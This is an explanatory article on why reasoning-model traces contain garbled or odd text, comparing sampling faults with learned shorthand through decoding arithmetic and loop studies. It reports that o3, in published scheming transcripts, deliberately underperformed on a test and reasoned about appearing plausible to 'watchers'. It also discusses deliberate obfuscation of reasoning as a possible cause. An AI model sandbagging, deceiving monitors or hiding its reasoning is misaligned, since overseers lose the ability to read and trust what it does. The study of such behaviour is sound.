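# Sampling artifacts and private shorthand as explanations of strange text in AI reasoning traces

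## The strange text and the explanations offered for it

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 (both from 2025), are language models that write out their working before they answer. Most of this working reads like someone thinking aloud in English, at length and with many false starts, but some of it is much harder to follow. Halfway through a chemistry problem, for example, a model can start producing unrelated words, write "disclaim" ten times, or use an everyday noun in a sense of its own. It often still goes on to give a clear answer.

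There are two main explanations for the strange text. One is that it results from how the model's output is generated, for example through an unlucky random draw, a loop or a badly configured server. The other is that training has taught the model a compressed dialect, which it uses consistently but outsiders haven't yet learned. The difference matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, because they can safely skip the strange text only if it is noise.

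### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model deals in tokens, which are units of text, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more, in many scripts. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. If x is the prompt and z the string of tokens z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, the probability of the whole string is a product:

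π(z | x) = π(z₁ | x) × π(z₂ | x, z₁) × π(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens already drawn. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that the model's output becomes input that later steps may use or ignore. A stray word therefore stays in the input to every later step.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its final answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Writing down intermediate results can help it get past that limit, much as pencil and paper help a person multiply 8,734 by 6,892 (an example from the essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*).

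Outcome-based reinforcement learning is the training that turned ordinary language models into strong reasoners. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For that case Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward as the average, over problems x with correct answers y, of

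π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) × π(z | x),

where the sum runs over every possible trace z. The trace affects the reward only by making the right answer more or less likely. Whether z is good English doesn't enter into it. Supervised fine-tuning works differently: there the model learns to imitate traces that somebody has already written, and the training penalises it token by token for departing from them.

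### Five kinds of specimen

The most extreme examples are runs of words and fragments with no visible connection to each other or to the problem. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) calls this "token soup" and likens it to picking each token almost uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) asked R1 how many organic products form when 1-bromobenzene-2-d reacts with sodium amide. The trace opens in plain, conversational English. Further on, the name of the composer Sibelius appears inside a chemical name, in "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". Near the end R1 writes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates", and shortly afterwards it gives a boxed answer of 2.

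Degenerate repetition looks quite different, with a few words recurring again and again. The best-known examples are from o3, in transcripts that OpenAI and the testing firm Apollo Research published in September 2025 as part of a study of scheming. One appears in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025). o3 has deliberately done badly on a test and is working out what to admit. It writes "they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" and repeats those verbs more than ten times. It then writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back" and returns to the question in readable English.

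Elsewhere o3 writes grammatical sentences that contain a single odd word, such as "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." 1a3orn takes "watchers" to mean humans who may be looking at the trace, and calls the usage slightly idiosyncratic. Kenku, a commenter on the post, read it as ordinary religious language, of the kind a person might use about beings who can read minds. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, thought the word made sense in its ordinary meaning. So there is some doubt about whether sentences like this are strange at all.

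Clipped grammar is even milder. Jose quotes a passage of reasoning about code: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." It leaves out an article and the "to" before "implement", but a programmer would have little trouble reading it, and plenty of programmers write notes to themselves in the same style.

The remaining kind is foreign script inside English. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra, lists several cases from traces about counting brackets. In one, the Chinese character for a falcon appears between "Then outer parentheses" and "might not be needed". In another, an Ethiopic letter interrupts the text. Neither character has anything to do with its surroundings. In other cases, the foreign script fits the sentence. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model of February 2026,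 OpenAI relays a report from Apollo Research that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, and that such words often made sense as replacements for the English ones. A reader who doesn't know the foreign language can't distinguish an unrelated character from a meaningful replacement, but the two probably call for different explanations.

Real traces also mix these kinds of strange text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, in which stray quotation marks alternate with "Ok.", "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." The fragment ends with an announcement of the final code steps. It contains some of the clipped style, some of the soup and a word that o3 also overused.

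### What "sampling artifact" covers

A sampling artifact is strange text caused by how the software draws tokens or runs the model, rather than by what the model has learned to write. The term covers three kinds of accident.

Decoding settings control how software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens. If sampling explains the strange text, a sensible token had a good chance of being chosen, but the draw landed on another. A second draw at the same point would most likely have produced normal text. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* gives this kind of explanation for its model's stray characters. It uses "gibberish" only for brief interruptions from which the trace recovers, and distinguishes these from repetition, numerical errors and corruption of the model's cache (its stored record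 of the text so far), because those tend to persist once they begin.

Strange text can also come from a serving fault, an error in the system that runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it, often at reduced numerical precision to save money. An error in such a setup distorts the token probabilities before sampling, so even cautious sampling can produce the wrong token. Nostalgebraist suspects that this caused R1's token soup. One reason is that a serving fault affects all the text a model produces, including the final answer, whereas a quirk of reasoning style should appear only in the reasoning.

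Accidents during training are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts that the model itself has sampled, and some of these contain stray tokens. The developer chooses a temperature for this sampling too, and *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) treats that choice as one of the pressures that might make traces illegible. If an attempt with a stray token happens to reach the right answer, the algorithm makes the whole attempt more probable, including the stray token. If this happens often enough, the model learns to write the token. The token is then no longer an artifact in the strict sense, and sampling more carefully afterwards won't remove it. This report calls such a habit a spandrel, meaning that it serves no function and that training reinforced it because it appeared in successful attempts.

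### What "private shorthand" claims

Private shorthand means words or clipped forms that a model uses with a consistent sense that differs from ordinary usage. Human languages change constantly but slowly, because speakers have to keep understanding each other. *On Thinkish* points out that a reasoning trace has no such listener. Tokens cost money and take time, English is full of redundancy, and training doesn't reward clarity in the trace, so it should favor whatever wording serves the model best. The essay calls the result "Thinkish", a nickname already current online, and compares it with Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English that people speak in Gibraltar, as convenient for insiders but tiring for everyone else.

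In the comments under the typology, 1a3orn replied that a model has little reason to invent a second code unrelated to ordinary English meanings. English already has "robust plan", "reasonable plan" and "clear plan", which differ slightly in meaning, and a model that knows English can already use those differences. The reply relies on research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens skills the model already had. If that is right, the model should have a strong tendency to use words with their existing meanings. 1a3orn presented this as a heuristic that experiments could overturn.

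Talk of a private language tends to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The words recur. The same odd terms turn up in independent traces more often than ordinary English would lead one to expect.
- The words have a stable meaning. A reader who has worked out what "watchers" refers to in one trace can carry that reading over to the next.
- The model relies on them. Its answers get worse without the words, because of what the words contribute.

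A strange term can recur, have a stable meaning, or be something the model relies on, and any of these can hold without the others. A verbal tic recurs without meaning anything. A term can have a stable meaning and still be unnecessary, if the model would have reached the answer just as well in standard English. A model could also rely on meaningless text, for instance if extra tokens help only by giving it more steps in which to compute. *On Thinkish* gives meanings for several of o3's words ("fudge" for sabotage, "cunning" for getting round a constraint) but notes that "illusions" and "overshadows" seem to change meaning from one context to the next, so the case for stable meaning is stronger for some of o3's words than for others.

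### 1a3orn's six causes

1a3orn's October 2025 post still has the broadest list of candidate causes. It lists six, which are not mutually exclusive, with rough predictions for each.

"New better language" is the strongest version of the private shorthand explanation. In this account, a word takes on a slightly different meaning because that helps the model reach rewarded answers. The meaning then shifts further, other words change too, and eventually the model has a working language that no human speaks. 1a3orn thinks the word frequencies in such a language should roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which describes how frequency falls with rank in human languages. Removing the new words should also hurt performance a great deal.

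Spandrels are compared to the habit of an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then keeps wearing red socks to important games. Reinforcement learning assigns credit even more crudely than the athlete does. If a model reasons well, repeats a word by mistake and still gets the answer, training makes both the good reasoning and the repetition more likely, and the repetition may recur alongside similar reasoning. Removing such text should do little or no harm to the model's performance.

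The context-refresh view holds that the nonsense helps a model get away from an approach it keeps returning to, but isn't itself reasoning. The model's recent text is full of that approach, and probably no single token would make the model disregard it. Several hundred tokens of filler move the old attempts further back in the text. 1a3orn finds this a somewhat plausible explanation of the "going insane" passage. If this view is right, the filler should appear in large blocks, and it should be scarcer in models that can call tools, since a tool call also breaks up the text. Deleting the filler should do some harm, at least to pass@k, the chance that one or more of k attempts succeeds.

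Another proposed explanation is deliberate obfuscation, meaning that models write strangely to stop humans from understanding their reasoning. 1a3orn lists it for completeness but doesn't find it credible, seeing no easy way for the behaviour to arise as long as training ignores what the trace contains. If the explanation were correct, strange words should be more common in puzzles where a human is likely to be checking up on the model, and less common in dull science questions.

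Natural drift doesn't require the strange text to benefit the model. The speech of people isolated on an island for four centuries will change without necessarily improving, and a reasoning trace may change in the same way if nothing keeps it in English. If so, penalising non-English text should not reduce performance. A commenter on 1a3orn's post, emanuelr, objected that the usual training algorithms discourage a model from moving far from its original probabilities, which ought to limit random drift.

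Conflicting shards are learned routines that interfere with each other when a problem triggers two at once, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Strange text from this cause should appear on unusual questions, such as a hard problem that combines two topics that rarely appear together. It shouldn't increase much over training.

1a3orn then charts the six explanations by whether they treat the strange text as useful and whether they treat it as thought. Most explanations in circulation treat it as both, and 1a3orn's most confident conclusion is that the other combinations deserve more attention. New better language clearly treats the text as both. Going by their definitions, context refresh is useful but not quite thought, a spandrel is neither, and natural drift is thought that gains nothing from its odd wording. 1a3orn admits that the scheme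 is probably too neat and expects the causes to combine. A run of tokens might begin as a spandrel, survive because it happens to refresh the context, and only later become part of the reasoning.

All six entries describe something that training did to the model. The chart has no entry for a temperature set too high at the time of use or a server with faulty arithmetic. Jose's shorter list, from the same month, also includes only effects of training: an unstable training run that leaves the model emitting random-looking text, "vestigial" tokens that training reinforced although they carry none of the reasoning, and a hidden code that packs in more information than English can. Anyone who starts from either list therefore assumes that the strange text comes from the model itself.

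### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help tell the explanations apart. In the table, "training accident turned habit" means spandrels, and the private shorthand row assumes that explanation's three claims are all true.

| Explanation | Lower temperature | Different provider, same settings | Same words in separate traces | Strange text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Stray tokens become rare | No change | No, the stray tokens vary | No loss, perhaps a gain |
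| Serving fault | Some strange text may remain, since the probabilities are already wrong | Strange text disappears at a sound provider | Mostly no | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| Training accident turned habit | Strange text remains | Strange text remains | Yes, with no settled sense | Little or no loss |
| Private shorthand | Strange text remains | Strange text remains | Yes, in a settled sense | Clear loss |

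Changing the temperature or provider separates strange text caused by how a model is run from text it has learned to produce, but it doesn't show whether the learned text is a habit or a shorthand. That requires testing whether the words keep the same meaning and what happens when they are removed, both of which are harder to measure than the effect of changing a setting.

Each test has limits. Comparing providers requires a model with published weights that several companies host, so the test works for R1 but not for o3. Recurrence has to be counted across traces, because a loop that prints "disclaim" fifty times in one transcript is a single event and is weak evidence about the model's wider vocabulary. Removal is the hardest of the four tests to interpret, because a trace with words cut out is unlike anything in the model's training, and accuracy may drop for that reason alone. Jose, who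 thinks the strange tokens do help the model indirectly, acknowledged in the discussion of 1a3orn's post that it is hard to separate this effect from the loss of useful tokens.

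## How sampling settings let random tokens into a long trace

Changing the temperature is the easiest of the four tests, since it takes only a second run with one number altered. Interpreting the result takes some arithmetic, because the number of random tokens in a trace depends on the temperature, the rules that exclude unlikely tokens and the length of the trace.

### Temperature and truncation

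At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between scores matter. A token whose score is d below another's is exp(d / T) times less likely, so a low temperature magnifies every gap and a high one shrinks it. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, and always choosing that token is known as greedy decoding.

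Most of the vocabulary makes no sense at any given point in a text. Each senseless token may be close to impossible, but there are so many of them that together they can hold a noticeable share of the probability. Many setups therefore add a truncation rule, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the candidates have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The common rules treat them differently:

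- Top-k sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the first k. With k = 2 it keeps the first two, whose probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the sorted list adding up probabilities and stops when the total reaches p. With p = 0.9 the running total is 0.50, then 0.80, then 0.92, so three tokens stay.
- Min-p multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction and drops everything below the result. With a fraction of 0.1 the cutoff is 0.05, so four tokens stay.

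The number of tokens that survive truncation depends heavily on whether the temperature is applied before or after it. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs for running models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. When the temperature comes first, the truncation rule works on probabilities that have already been flattened. Across ten models, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 from 2 to about 90,000. The median for min-p 0.1 rose from 1 to 14, because its cutoff scales with the top token's probability, which falls slowly.

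### A worked example

Imagine that at every step of a trace one good token stands 16 logits above 100,000 bad ones, which all have the same score. Without truncation, the chance of drawing a bad token is

100,000 × exp(−16 / T) / (1 + 100,000 × exp(−16 / T)).

The table gives the result at three temperatures, with the number of stray tokens to expect in a trace of 20,000.

| Temperature | Share of probability on bad tokens | Strays, no truncation | Strays, top-p 0.95 | Strays, top-k 20 |
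|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00003% | 0.005 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.1% | 220 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 2,800 | 1,900 | 0.6 |

These numbers are illustrative. Real text doesn't have exactly one good continuation at every step, and the counts depend heavily on the assumed gap. With a gap of 22 logits instead of 16, the number of stray tokens at T = 1 would fall from 220 to fewer than one. The bad tokens' share also rises steeply with temperature in real models, because the rise comes from the exponential in the formula. In this example, doubling the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 multiplies that share by about half a million.

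At T = 0.6 and T = 1, the good token alone holds more than 95% of the probability, so top-p 0.95 discards every bad token. At T = 1.2 the good token holds only 86%, so top-p has to admit about 64,000 bad tokens to reach 95%, and bad tokens are sampled two thirds as often as they would be without top-p. The change happens abruptly, just above T = 1.1. Min-p at 0.1 would keep out all the bad tokens until the temperature was nearly 7.

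The example also makes top-p look slightly better than it is, because real text has steps where many continuations are plausible and no token's probability is near 95%. At T = 1, Roush and colleagues found that top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens but a mean of 73, because it kept many low-ranked tokens at uncertain steps. So top-p can occasionally let through a stray token even at a moderate temperature.

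### From one stray token to the next

A stray token stays in the context for every later step. It doesn't always do harm. R1 finished the sentence sensibly after "Sibelius" turned up in its chemistry trace, for example. But an odd context can also flatten the next token's probabilities or shift them towards other topics, which makes a second stray token more likely than the first was.

This feedback must be very strong to produce token soup. If a stray token follows a normal one once in 10,000 draws but follows another stray half the time, strays come in runs of two on average, and 99.98% of the trace is still clean. For strays to make up half of the trace, they would have to follow other strays 99.99% of the time. A model that usually recovers from a stray will therefore produce scattered intrusions, like the ones in Zyphra's traces about brackets. Token soup requires a model that almost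 never recovers, or settings (or a server) that make strays common from the start.

Real models condition on the whole text, not just the last token, so the chance of recovery may fall as random tokens accumulate. Roush and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the failure of long outputs: many small sampling errors each push the model further from familiar text. Their measurements only partly support it. They had ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction and another model grade successive stretches out of 10. With top-k at T = 1.5, the score fell from 3.2 to 1.5. But at T = 1 it also fell, from around 5 to around 2.5, under every truncation rule, and much of that decline came from loops. With top-p at T = 2, the text was word salad from the first stretch, so later errors could hardly make it worse.

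Long traces are also more exposed to stray tokens simply because they contain more draws. If one draw in 10,000 produces a stray token, a 2,000-token text has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 20,000-token text has an 86% chance. It is less clear whether length also makes each draw riskier. When Roush and colleagues hid facts in novels of up to a million tokens, the models became less certain of the right answer as the novel got longer, and the rules that admit unlikely tokens lost more accuracy. When the models had to continue a novel instead, uncertainty rose with depth for some and fell for others, and the damage from loose truncation didn't grow. The number of tokens a model writes therefore seems to matter more than the number it reads.

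### Why the final answer may still be readable

One objection to the sampling explanation is that a fault in sampling should corrupt the answer as well as the trace, because the software usually draws both with the same settings. A model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss writes its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text with markers in between, and a separate program then sorts the text into two streams, as the developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026. Yet every model in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that wrote illegible reasoning went back to legible text afterwards. Jose takes this as evidence that the models hadn't simply lost the ability to stay coherent over a long text.

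The objection is weak when stray tokens are rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, a trace of 20,000 tokens should contain about two strays, while an answer of 300 tokens would have none 97% of the time. The objection has more force when strays are common. At the 1.1% rate from the worked example, a 300-token answer would be clean only about 3% of the time. If every tenth token in a passage was random, luck could not plausibly explain 300 clean tokens after it.

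A model might still recover in that case if its probabilities are more sharply peaked in answers than in reasoning. This is plausible because the question and the readable parts of the trace are still in the context. The marker that opens the answer also signals a kind of text that training has kept clean, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't grade the trace itself. In the worked example, widening the gap from 16 to 22 logits inside the answer would remove nearly all the stray tokens. Jose suggests that training makes models more likely to write legible text at first, but that this effect fades as the trace gets longer. He offers this as an alternative to the explanation that models lose coherence, but it would also explain why the same sampling settings do more damage late in a trace than at the start of an answer.

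The answers aren't always clean, either. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist recalls seeing random tokens in R1's answers as well as its reasoning when a host had configured the model badly. A clean answer is therefore compatible with a sampling fault if the trace has only a few stray tokens, but after a trace full of them it suggests that the model's probabilities changed where the answer began. Somebody with the weights could measure that change.

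### The settings that developers recommend

DeepSeek recommends running R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Low temperatures encourage loops, and high ones make stray tokens more likely.

*QwQ-32B*, the model card for a reasoning model Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, gives more detailed advice. It recommends T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 instead of greedy decoding, again to avoid endless repetition. It also suggests top-k with k between 20 and 40 to filter out rare tokens, so the team apparently didn't think a temperature of 0.6 and top-p were enough to keep them out.

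The card also covers the presence penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. Qwen permits values up to 2 to reduce loops but warns that a high value may cause occasional language mixing. This is probably because the penalty lowers the score of an English word the model has already used but not that of its Chinese equivalent. A foreign word that fits the sentence can therefore come from a decoding setting, even if it looks at first like a learned habit.

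*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 0.6 as the default Qwen-style temperature for Qwen3. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) says the usual recommendations are between 0.6 and 1, to avoid loops and encourage the model to explore other lines of reasoning.

DeepSeek's newer advice is at the top of that range. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page by the hosting company FriendliAI, DeepSeek recommends T = 1 for the August 2026 version of V4 Pro, with top-p 0.95 when the model works as an agent and 1.0 otherwise. The instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* also use T = 1 and top-p 1.0. A top-p of 1.0 removes nothing, so any token in the vocabulary can be drawn. If V4 Pro writes clean traces with this setting, its senseless tokens must have far less probability than those in the worked example.

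No single temperature is safe for all models. A temperature of 1 could easily explain a strange trace from R1, since DeepSeek warned of incoherent output outside a lower range, but it would be a poor explanation for one from V4 Pro.

### Experiments that vary the temperature

The evidence on temperature is informal for the traces at the centre of the dispute. In a comment that nostalgebraist quotes, Jose recalled that a low temperature also reduced R1's illegible reasoning. He gave no figures, and the providers he was recalling differed in other ways too. The sampling explanation predicts such a reduction, but his comment isn't enough to estimate how much of the strange text would remain at a temperature of 0.6 on a server that works correctly.

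Roush and colleagues provide much better measurements, though of accuracy rather than strange words. They ran six open reasoning models of up to 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. With top-p 0.95, accuracy fell from 42.4% at T = 0.6 to 37.5% at T = 1 and 27.4% at T = 1.3. Min-p at 0.1 gave 41.7%, 41.8% and 36.0% at the same temperatures. Top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, stayed between 39.6% and 41.2% throughout. Dividing all the logits by T doesn't change which tokens meet that condition, so changing the temperature can't let in new ones. On programming problems, a 27-billion-parameter model lost about ten points at T = 1.3 under top-p and almost nothing under the tighter rules.

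Three of the authors had helped develop min-p, so they had some interest in the outcome, but top-nσ, which they did not invent, did best overall.

They also tested coding agents, which fix bugs in real software by issuing commands. A single stray character or broken quotation mark can make a command unusable. With top-p 0.9, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 36 of 100 bugs at T = 1, one at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2. With top-nσ, it fixed 36, 45 and 51 at the same temperatures. At T = 1.5, agents using top-p issued an average of 6.6 malformed commands per attempt, compared with 0.08 for agents using top-nσ.

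A high temperature spreads probability among the sensible tokens and also admits senseless ones. To separate these effects, Roush and colleagues selected the permitted tokens at T = 1 and then applied a higher temperature to the draw. In a test on fiction, min-p kept its normal quality up to T = 3 this way, with scores above 4 out of 10. When they applied temperature first, as is usual, the score fell to little more than 1. So most of the damage came from the extra tokens, and little from greater randomness among the plausible ones. The change in order helped top-p less, because top-p already admits some unlikely tokens at T = 1.

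Google's Gemma-4-31B was an exception. At T = 1.5, it fixed about as many bugs under every rule tested. In long forced outputs at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step for Gemma, compared with between 28,000 and 143,000 for three other models. The researchers suspect a built-in limit on Gemma's logits but didn't isolate it. Two models with identical settings can therefore differ enormously in how many stray tokens they admit. If one model writes strange text and another doesn't at the same temperature, that isn't enough to show that training taught the first one a dialect.

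Below T = 1, the effects are small and mixed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. Accuracy varied by up to 15%, but the best scores tended to come at higher temperatures. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* reports that a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight improved from 60.6% under greedy decoding to 65.0% at T = 0.6, mainly because it looped less. A smaller Qwen3 model, compressed in the same way, stayed at 16–17% at both settings, presumably because its probabilities were too distorted for any sampling method to help.

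Other studies found changes too small to interpret. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 32.1% at T = 0.7 and 29.5% at T = 1, and the study suggests that incoherence was setting in. But with 156 runs at each temperature, the difference is four answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with T = 0.6 on 60 problems and found that a Llama model dropped from 66.7% to 60.0%, also a difference of about four problems. Chance alone can easily produce differences this small. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. By contrast, when Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, repeated an evaluation with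 64 attempts per problem, no score moved by more than 1.4 points.

The accuracy results don't directly measure how many words in a trace are strange, since a model can solve a problem despite a few stray tokens or fail in perfect English. They do show that ordinary settings don't fill most reasoning models' traces with noise, and that problems begin somewhere between T = 1 and T = 1.5, depending on the model and the truncation rule. All of these experiments changed the temperature only after training. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, some models trained at a high temperature were accurate and still wrote nonsensical tokens.

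### The log-probability test

A more direct test is to check how likely the model found the strange token. Anyone with the model's weights can feed the finished trace back in and read off the probability the model assigned to each token, given everything before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability. A bad token in the worked example has a natural log-probability of about −16 at T = 1, while a word that the model has learned to use in such a place might have a probability of 30%, or a log-probability of about −1.2. If "Sibelius" scores −16 after "the benz", sampling picked a very unlikely token, whereas a score of −1.2 means the word was among the model's likely continuations.

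A stray token changes the context for the tokens after it, so the first strange token in a run is the most informative. Likewise, when the vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces, the first piece may make the others almost certain. Any long trace will contain some unlikely tokens by chance, so counting them is better than picking out striking cases. At each step, one can add up the probabilities of all the tokens below some threshold, say one in 10,000. The sum over the whole trace is the number of such tokens that fair sampling at T = 1 should produce. A trace with many more was sampled at a higher temperature or came from a system whose probabilities differed from those of the copy used for scoring.

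Because of this last possibility, a low score doesn't identify the type of accident. A faulty server may give a senseless token a high probability when a sound copy of the same model would give it a low one. Comparing the server's own log-probabilities with the sound copy's would show whether the token came from an unlucky draw or a server fault. A high score on the sound copy shows that the model learned to write the word, but not whether the word means anything, so it can't distinguish a spandrel from private shorthand.

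Neither Jose nor nostalgebraist, who repeated Jose's experiments with a different provider, reports log-probabilities for R1's strange passages. Both used another model to grade legibility. Others could calculate the log-probabilities, since R1's weights are public and both writers released their transcripts. Outsiders can't do this for o3, because OpenAI and Apollo Research have published transcripts but OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. Users of closed models may not see the original tokens at all, since Ronacher presumes that a simpler model redacts and summarises the reasoning before they see it.

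For o3's favourite words, recurrence is a partial substitute. If stray tokens were drawn evenly from 100,000 bad ones, each would have a one in 100,000 chance of being "watchers", and the same word would almost never appear by accident in several independent traces. Real strays aren't spread so evenly, and a word that has appeared once in a trace is more likely to appear there again. But random draws at a high temperature are still a poor explanation for a small set of odd words that recurs across transcripts.

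## Why models repeat the same phrase

Loops are most common when sampling is least random, which makes them the opposite problem from random tokens. "It's just sampling" can therefore refer to either problem, and the usual fix for one makes the other worse.

Researchers knew about loops long before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues brought loops to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which showed that GPT-2-era models wrote bland, repetitive text at low temperatures. Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but became a problem again with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured how often reasoning models loop and proposed two causes.

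### How a loop sustains itself

Some training text repeats the same line many times, and after several copies the best guess for what comes next is another copy. Each copy of a phrase in a trace therefore makes the next one more likely. Pipis and colleagues looked at token probabilities in real traces and found nothing unusual at the start of a loop, but the model became more and more confident as the loop continued. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same thing in older models.

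Suppose a phrase is ten tokens long, and at each token the continuation that repeats the phrase has a logit 5 higher than the only alternative, which would end the loop. At T = 1, the chance of leaving the loop is 0.67% per token, or 6.5% per copy, so the phrase appears about 15 times on average. At T = 0.5, it appears about 2,200 times. If repetition makes the model more confident and widens the gap to 10 logits, the average at T = 1 is also about 2,200, because the probabilities depend only on the gap divided by the temperature.

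A loop can become permanent if each repetition makes the model less likely to leave it. If the chance of leaving stayed at 10% per repetition, every loop would eventually end. If it started at 10% and halved with each repetition, about four in five loops would continue until the model reached its token limit.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Each model made 20 attempts per problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per attempt and no repetition penalty. An attempt counted as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature 0 and looped less as the temperature rose.

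Most of the nine are distilled models, or students, which learned to reason by imitating traces from another model, their teacher.

| Model | Teacher | Attempts with a loop at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1 | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then some reinforcement learning | 45% |
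| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

Within a family, smaller models loop more. The smaller OpenThinker3 student loops in 30% of attempts, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop only as often as the teacher, so most of the student's loops must come from what it failed to learn.

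Small differences in the table mean little. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same text each time, so the 20 attempts per problem add little information and the effective sample size is about 60. The standard error for a rate of 30% is therefore about six percentage points. The gap between the two Phi-4 models could be chance, but the gap between 76% and 37% is much too large for that. As far as this comparison shows, reinforcement learning neither caused nor stopped the loops, although Phi-4-reasoning-plus received only a little of it.

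Models usually looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more often on easier problems, apparently because after solving a problem they often repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." until they ran out of tokens.

The rates also depend on what counts as a loop. When Pipis and colleagues lowered the threshold to ten tokens repeated ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they checked were harmless, such as a formula that the model had to use many times. The stricter threshold would probably miss o3's "disclaim" passage, which repeats a few short words a dozen or so times.

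### Two proposed causes

Real traces are too messy to show why a student model loops, so Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle. A start point leads to a junction, from which five paths run to five end points, one of which is the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

The model easily learns to return to the start, but learning which path to take at the junction is hard because it has to work out from a jumbled list of connections which one leads to the goal. A model that can't tell the five paths apart does best in training by spreading the 0.7 evenly, which gives each path 0.14. Returning to the start still has probability 0.3, making it the most likely single move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. In general, if the easy move has probability p and the model can't tell n hard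 moves apart, greedy decoding loops when p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, this happens when there are at least three paths.

The researchers call this risk aversion. A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much as expected from the arithmetic. Under greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a path. Shorter paths made the choice at the junction easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

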